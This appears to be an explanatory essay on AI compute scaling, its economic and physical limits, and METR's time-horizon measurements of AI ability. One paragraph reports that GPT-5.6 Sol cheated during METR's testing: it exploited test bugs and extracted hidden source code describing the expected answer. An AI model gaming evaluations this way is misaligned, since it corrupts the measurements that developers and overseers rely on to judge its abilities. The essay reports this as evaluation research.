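More chips cost more money, and a longer run uses them for longer. The dashboard's figures also suggest that spending drives most of the growth. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed 5. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. This is only a rough check because the two rates cover different years, but better chips alone would clearly have produced much slower growth than a doubling every five months.

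Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in computing used to train AI. A company that trains for too long ends up with a model made with outdated chips and methods, when it could have started later with better ones. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029. The length of runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Without that increase, growth in training compute would drop from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless companies added chips faster.

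### Spending against the size of the economy

Training compute has been growing by twice the yearly factor of the chip supply, partly because the largest AI companies have taken a growing share of the world's chips. In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled. If two companies that together had a fifth of the total kept growing fourfold a year while the total kept tripling, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

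The growth then has to come from higher spending. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate while the world economy grew by 5 per cent a year, it would reach a tenth of world output in about five years and all of it in under ten.

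Spending would reach its limits sooner if computing grew fourfold a year. With chips improving by 49 per cent a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030. World output today is a little over $100 trillion. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, the growth of computing has to slow, but it can continue because companies that spend the same amount every year still add chips, and each year's chips are better.

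### The same result from less compute

Better algorithms improve models, as does more computing power. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. If training a model to a given level of performance once took 10²⁵ operations and now takes 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers multiply this gain by the actual training compute to get "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result.

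The simplest way to measure progress in algorithms is to pick a level of ability and track how fast the least compute needed to reach it falls. Some researchers instead fit a statistical model to compute, ability and release date together. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses prices. The cost of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Counting only open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves a gain of about 3-fold a year from better algorithms.

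Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, estimates about 6-fold a year with its main method, but its direct comparisons between models range from 2- to 400-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a central estimate of 60-fold by combining the trends at different ability levels using subjective weights. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability would halve every two months, compared with every seven and a half months at threefold a year.

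In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He also shows how badly simple comparisons between models can fail as a way to estimate this rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year. One of Ho's earlier estimates assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this might have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold.

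It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which underlies current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scale. In Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparent progress may therefore come from two old inventions whose benefit grows with compute, rather than from many new ones. However, the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the authors had to extrapolate by five powers of ten to reach the scale of large models.

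If efficiency gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would slow them too. Ho thinks a large part of the gains comes from better training data, and that part may depend less on scale. As evidence, he notes that AI abilities improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute didn't grow much.

### Electricity, buildings, chips, money and data

Electricity supply looks manageable for now in the two largest markets, the United States and China. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average US generating capacity and 2.5 per cent of China's, but about half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. If US demand doubled every year from 5 per cent of capacity in late 2027, it would reach 40 per cent in late 2030.

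Construction takes longer than the growth rates suggest. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses enough power for roughly a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years from the start of construction. Training compute would grow about 30-fold in that time at its old pace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for individual sites. Epoch AI dates these projects from satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment on the roofs. Its estimates of cooling capacity can be off by a factor of two.

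The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Doubling every seven months from November 2026 would bring the record to about 6 million by then, so the trend will slow unless someone builds a larger site than Hyperion.

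Bigger projects also take longer to build, which delays the decision on the next one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't fund a thousandfold increase in computing at once. They pay for one step, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Renting chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. At the existing growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer waits move this to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be considerably smaller, and xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days.

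Chips themselves are scarce. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, rather than the processors. Its guide to AI chips, updated in November and listed in *Our latest work*, still describes demand as exceeding supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

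Money is becoming a tighter limit on this growth. From 2023 to early 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations grew about 23 per cent. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. At the end of October, Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*, reported that the five biggest technology companies were spending more than their operations brought in. On Epoch AI's trend, Meta would have reached that point in the third quarter of 2027, but Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, found that it got there a year early.

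The companies remain profitable and can borrow, sell shares or use savings, so the crossing is not a hard limit on spending. Spending has not slowed yet. Fitzgerald puts it at more than $210 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. But further growth now depends on lenders and shareholders as well as the companies' own income.

Financial analysts expect spending by the largest cloud companies to level off sharply after 2027. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, it rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. With flat spending, the computing power bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. But analysts' recent forecasts have been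 unreliable. Their consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

The supply of text is harder to estimate. Our World in Data finds that the datasets used to train language models have tripled in size every year since 2010. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. If datasets keep tripling every year, a stock ten times as large would last only about two years longer. Developers can respond by reusing text or training on material that other models generate, and Ho's account of efficiency suggests that such data can be very effective.

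### How long the trend can last

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably continue until 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for growth to stop sooner. Other Epoch AI writers are less confident. The lead-times article predicted that training compute would keep growing fivefold a year for only another one or two years, as companies moved computing from other uses into training. The May 2026 newsletter called the growth of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

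*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Growth would slow about fourfold if spending stopped rising and only performance per dollar improved, because the doubling time would go from 5.2 months to 1.7 years. At that rate, the roughly six years of growth that followed ChatGPT would take more than twenty years to repeat.

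The difference is large even by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends fivefold annual growth to that year and gets about 3,000 times as much training compute over five years. Two years at that rate followed by three at 1.49 times a year would give about 80 times as much. Such an abrupt drop is unlikely, but spending can't keep growing at its present rate far into the 2030s without an economic boom that has not yet begun.

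### What a slowdown would do to AI's abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They measured ability by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI is predicted to complete with a given probability. They started from the observations that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and that compute had also grown at a constant rate.

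In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute: Y = F(A · C), where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute of their own, E, and ideas may become harder to find as A rises:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The constants β and λ are positive. Dividing by A shows that its percentage growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β, which stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, A therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research compute, then both C and A grow in proportion to the growth of that total, and so does Y:

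growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1 per cent rise in training compute. The paper puts ε at about 0.45 and uses 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. A tenfold rise in research compute therefore lengthens the time horizon nearly eightfold. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too.

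One forecast of future compute combines OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, as reported in the press in 2025, with the assumption that performance per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Compute then stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. An AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

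A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the work toward them remains when it begins. Suppose progress drops to a third of its old speed at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 had one year of progress left, which now takes three, so it comes two years late. A milestone due at the start of 2031 had three years left, which now take nine, so it comes six years late.

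The weakest step is the link from compute to ability. Any two quantities that grow at constant rates have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other, so the history since 2019 can't establish the link. The paper therefore compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose methods hardly vary. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and one shared slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation that remained within each model family and test. This supports the link, but the evidence comes from only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. Allowing for diminishing returns lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability.

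Other errors would shorten the delay. The projection comes from one company, which could be wrong about its own future. Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was still tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, but these figures can't show whether growth will slow around 2028, as projected. Abilities could also keep improving through better data or training methods while compute grows slowly, as Ho thinks they recently did. The proportionality that the whole forecast assumes would then no longer hold.

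The model also leaves out human researchers because it assumes that compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms. Adding them changes little. The paper estimates that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent. But it explicitly excludes the case in which AI systems do the research and improve their own software fast enough to make up for scarce compute. The forecast would no longer hold once that began.

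## Are AI's abilities growing exponentially?

Those forecasts use the time horizon because it is one of the few measures of AI's abilities that can keep doubling. Most tests give a percentage, which cannot exceed 100. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's chart of time horizons has become the best-known evidence that AI's abilities, like the computing behind them, grow exponentially.

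### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks on a computer as quickly as they can, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of 1 × 4. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

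AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff check suspicious successes for cheating. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This curve describes how one model does on tasks of different lengths, so it can't show whether progress over time will level off. The values of h and β are those that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

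A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Alexander Barry's analysis for METR gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. AI models usually finish several times faster than people do when they succeed. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and it does some much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

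### How fast the horizon has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured many of the models (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The table combines those results with METR's figures for two later models.

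| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
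| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | not reliable |

The first five rows are not perfectly comparable with the rest because they predate a correction METR made to its fitting method in March 2026. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days (3.6-fold growth a year). From 2023 on, it doubled every 131 days (sevenfold a year), and from 2024 on, every 89 days (17-fold a year). Growth was slower on the older set of tasks, where the horizon doubled every 165 days from 2023 on and every 109 days from 2024 on. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks.

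METR updated the chart again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon of the best models keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which makes it about ten times longer each year.

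### How precise these numbers are

The slope of the chart is much better established than any single point on it, especially the points for the newest models. In the January set, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Just five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's David Rein stressed that the result for Opus 4.6 is "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reports.

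Barry found that doing better on easy tasks can shorten a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at very easy tasks, and those failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50 per cent line at a longer task length. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut it to about 7 hours. Errors in the human times also matter, and Barry estimates that one in five of the experts' guesses is wrong by more than a factor of four.

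METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but could not get a robust measurement of its time horizon because the model cheated. It exploited bugs in the test more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same setup, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

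The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors cancel out. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

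An error in measuring task length changes the measured doubling time only if it is proportionally larger for longer tasks. Suppose METR measures the four-minute tasks correctly but overestimates the length of the 16-hour tasks by a factor of two. The rise from four minutes to 16 hours then looks like 7.9 doublings when it was 6.9, and the true doubling time is about 14 per cent longer than the measured one. That is tolerable over three years. But between o3 and Claude Mythos Preview the horizon rose from two hours to at least 16, which is only three doublings, and the same error would remove one of them. The evidence for exponential growth since 2019 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it sped up in the past year or two.

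### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The chart covers a narrow kind of work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check the results. Most jobs require people to know what came before, cooperate with others, and work toward goals that nobody has written down precisely. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since someone familiar with the project would often be faster. AI models did worse on the messier tasks in the original paper, and in a later study their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

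Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people timed on them are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The second objection matters less for the trend, because a group that is uniformly fast or slow shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The first is more serious, because no recalculation can show how a model would do on work that METR never tested.

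Horizons also differ widely between fields. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original paper's main authors, writes that they are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse. A horizon 100 times shorter is between six and seven doublings behind. If it also doubled every 131 days, those tasks would be only about two and a half years behind software. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels.

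The measure fails in some kinds of work because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for an AI. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success, though expensive jobs presumably take longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time was also a poor guide to AI success. Where task length doesn't predict success, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50 per cent means very little.

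AI may have improved unusually fast at mathematics and programming because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. A computer can run a program or compare a numerical result, but it can't quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR's tests also need automatic scoring, so they favour the abilities that companies find easiest to train. Kwa points out that anything a computer can grade can also serve as training material.

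METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability on two tasks at one time, but they can't show how fast that ability is rising, because METR has no comparable earlier results.

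### Whether growth has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of ability. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many tests. The others were an index of mathematics tests, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

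The eight curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola. The kind of growth each one implies depends on the measure. On the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth, and a curve that bends upward means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

A flexible curve can always fit past data more closely than a simpler one, whether or not its bends reflect a real trend. The researchers therefore tested how well each curve predicted later data. They fitted the curves to the results up to a certain date, compared their predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result and repeated the process. They also checked whether dropping a single result, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve did best.

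On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the first, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024. They started at a higher level than the older models and then improved two to three times as fast. Dividing the models this way is a simplification, because companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer within the same few months, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

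WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on such conditions. This fits the suspicion that progress has sped up most where companies focus their training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration all rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

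Two separate lines mean that the doubling time got shorter once, when reasoning models arrived, and then stayed the same. If it kept getting shorter, growth would be faster than exponential and would soon differ greatly from what the two lines predict. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data up to April 2026 were not enough to tell which was happening. The study tested eight curves, none of which has a ceiling as a logistic curve does, though a line with a break in it could turn toward slower growth.

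There are signs of a further speed-up since then. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that Anthropic calls the AECI (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's broader estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). How much of the speed-up comes from AI that helps with AI research is a separate question.

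### The case for a curve that is already flattening

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data fit a curve that levels off at least as well as an exponential. It fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

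A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The record-setting models on either side of that date had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, so the curve implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes.

The result depends on how one measures the error between curve and data. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would be wrong by about five minutes, which adds roughly 30 to the total. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 10 per cent adds about 300. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on the six years of growth before them. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts the same at any length. That is the better choice here, because METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon, historically about a factor of two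 in each direction, and a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the points with the widest error bars.

The analysis also omits Claude Opus 4.5. METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for that model in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That is well above 200 minutes, but the estimate's wide uncertainty interval included lower values, so this model alone could not have refuted the curve. Including it would still have moved the inflection point.

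The paper's second argument is more interesting. Ge and colleagues split ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the underlying model, r is what reasoning adds, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Each part follows its own logistic curve. Because the parts are multiplied, their product can look like one long exponential if a new method starts to rise just as an old one levels off. For a simplified version with several such parts, the paper proves that growth is exponential at first, slows as the parts level off one after another, and ends after the last one does. In the middle stretch, the percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of parts still rising.

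When this model was fitted to METR's data, the turning point of the underlying ability fell in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, but said it would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

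METR answers the general point, without naming the paper, in its published explanation of its method. It says it doesn't fit a logistic curve because the growth of time horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data lead to wildly different ceilings. The second reason is correct, as Cook's simulations showed, but it also means that the data can't rule out a ceiling.

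Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too early. His chart showed that the next model to come out landed far above the predicted curve. He also applied his rule of thumb for trends that nobody understands. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another s years is s/(T + s). Counting from 2019, AI's trend had lasted seven years, so its chance of ending within two more was 2/9, or 22 per cent. But people do know something about what drives this trend, including the limits on money and chips.

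Measurements since February count against the forecast. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the simple logistic curve's implied ceiling. Barry's least favourable adjustments, which allow for errors in the human times and leave out public tasks, still give about five hours.

The two-part model did better for a while because it followed METR's old trend until the summer. That trend, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every 196 days, reaches about six hours in June 2026. A logistic curve can at most double after its turning point, so reasoning could at most double the horizon after June. The underlying ability was well past its own turning point and had little left to add. The model therefore implies a plateau not far above 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is roughly three times as long, though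 METR measured it on a newer set of tasks.

Another result casts doubt on the idea that the underlying ability levelled off in 2024. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the model probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this figure would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The comparison isn't exact, because training in written reasoning may also improve a model's unwritten answers.

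The forecast that a particular curve would flatten in mid-2026 has been wrong so far. This doesn't refute the hypothesis that growth comes from a series of methods, each with its own limit. That hypothesis would be very hard to refute, because any continued growth can be attributed to the next method.

The old exponential trend was also too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for that date and given about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In November, METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

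### Why one index rises in a line while another doubles

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rises by about 14 points a year, while METR's time horizon doubles several times a year. The same improvement can appear as linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon.

Both rest on item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different tests. It gives each test-taker an ability, A, and each question a difficulty, D, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. In its simplest form:

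log of the odds of success = A − D

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 and the chance is 50 per cent. The ECI is a measure of A. To get from there to a time horizon, one needs to know how difficulty depends on the length of a task. In METR's data it rises roughly with the logarithm of the length, so that each doubling adds the same amount:

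D = c + k · log₂ t

The constant c is the difficulty of a task one unit of time long, and k is the difficulty that each doubling adds. The 50% time horizon h is the length at which D equals A:

h = 2^((A − c)/k)

If A rises by the same number of points every year, the exponent also rises by a constant amount, and h grows exponentially. If doubling a task's length makes it five points harder, an ability that rises by 14 points a year doubles the horizon 2.8 times a year, or about every 130 days. That matches the doubling time METR has measured since 2023, so five points is a reasonable guess for k.

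One possible reason for the logarithm is that long tasks consist of many steps. Suppose a model fails at 1 per cent of steps and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at 69 steps. If it fails at 0.5 per cent of steps, its chance falls to one half at 138. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task it can finish, while its success rate per step rises only from 99 per cent to 99.5 and then 99.75. Ge and colleagues cite a study by Sinha and others that makes this argument. The calculation is idealised, because real models can often notice and repair their mistakes.

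Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of time. They re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

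The GPT-4-era model that seemed to leap ahead through that range may therefore have improved only a little. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly, their chart was almost identical to METR's after rescaling, so METR's exponential reflects steady gains in ability over the whole range. The longest January tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relationship continues beyond that. If a month-long project is hardly more difficult for an AI than a week-long one, the horizon could rise sharply with little change in ability. The horizon could also stall while ability kept rising.

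A constant percentage growth rate makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero, such as time. A ten-hour task takes people twice as long as a five-hour task, so the horizon can meaningfully be said to grow exponentially. For software tasks with checkable results, it has done so since 2019, and its doubling time has shortened.

The ECI has no true zero. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-5's score is 15 per cent higher, but it would be 67 per cent higher if Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score. The Celsius scale also has no true zero, which is why 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. The ECI can show whether progress is speeding up relative to the tests that went into it, but neither it nor any other index of general ability can show that AI is becoming a certain percentage more capable each year.

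Doubling the time horizon therefore doesn't make an AI twice as intelligent or twice as useful. Kwa warns that it doesn't double the share of work that companies can automate, because an AI that needs help half as often probably fails in more complicated ways, and each failure takes a person longer to fix. Some work also isn't worth handing to an AI unless it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

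### A score that cannot pass 100 per cent

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients have paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

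The score rose 16.5-fold in 13 months, from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. It can't do so again, since that would take it to 682 per cent. The failure rate fell by only two-fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent. The odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) rose 27-fold, or nearly five doublings, from about 1:39 to about 7:10.

Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep growing exponentially while the percentage levels off. If they rose 27-fold again over the next 13 months, the score would reach 95 per cent, and after another 13 months it would be 99.8 per cent:

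| | October 2025 | November 2026 | After another 27-fold rise | After two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.5% | 41.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Odds of success | 0.026 | 0.70 | 19 | 530 |
| Gain in percentage points | | 38.8 | 53.8 | 4.7 |

When the odds grow exponentially, the percentage follows a logistic curve. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that progress had stalled, even though the odds were still growing at the same rate. The last two columns are arithmetic, not a forecast. Two scores can't establish a trend, and some clients' briefs may be too vague for any agent to satisfy, which would put the real ceiling below 100%.

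The start and end points also come from whichever model was best at the time. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent, roughly half Claude Fable 5.2's score. GPT-6 Astra finishes METR's week-long tasks about half the time but produces acceptable work on only about one in five freelance projects.

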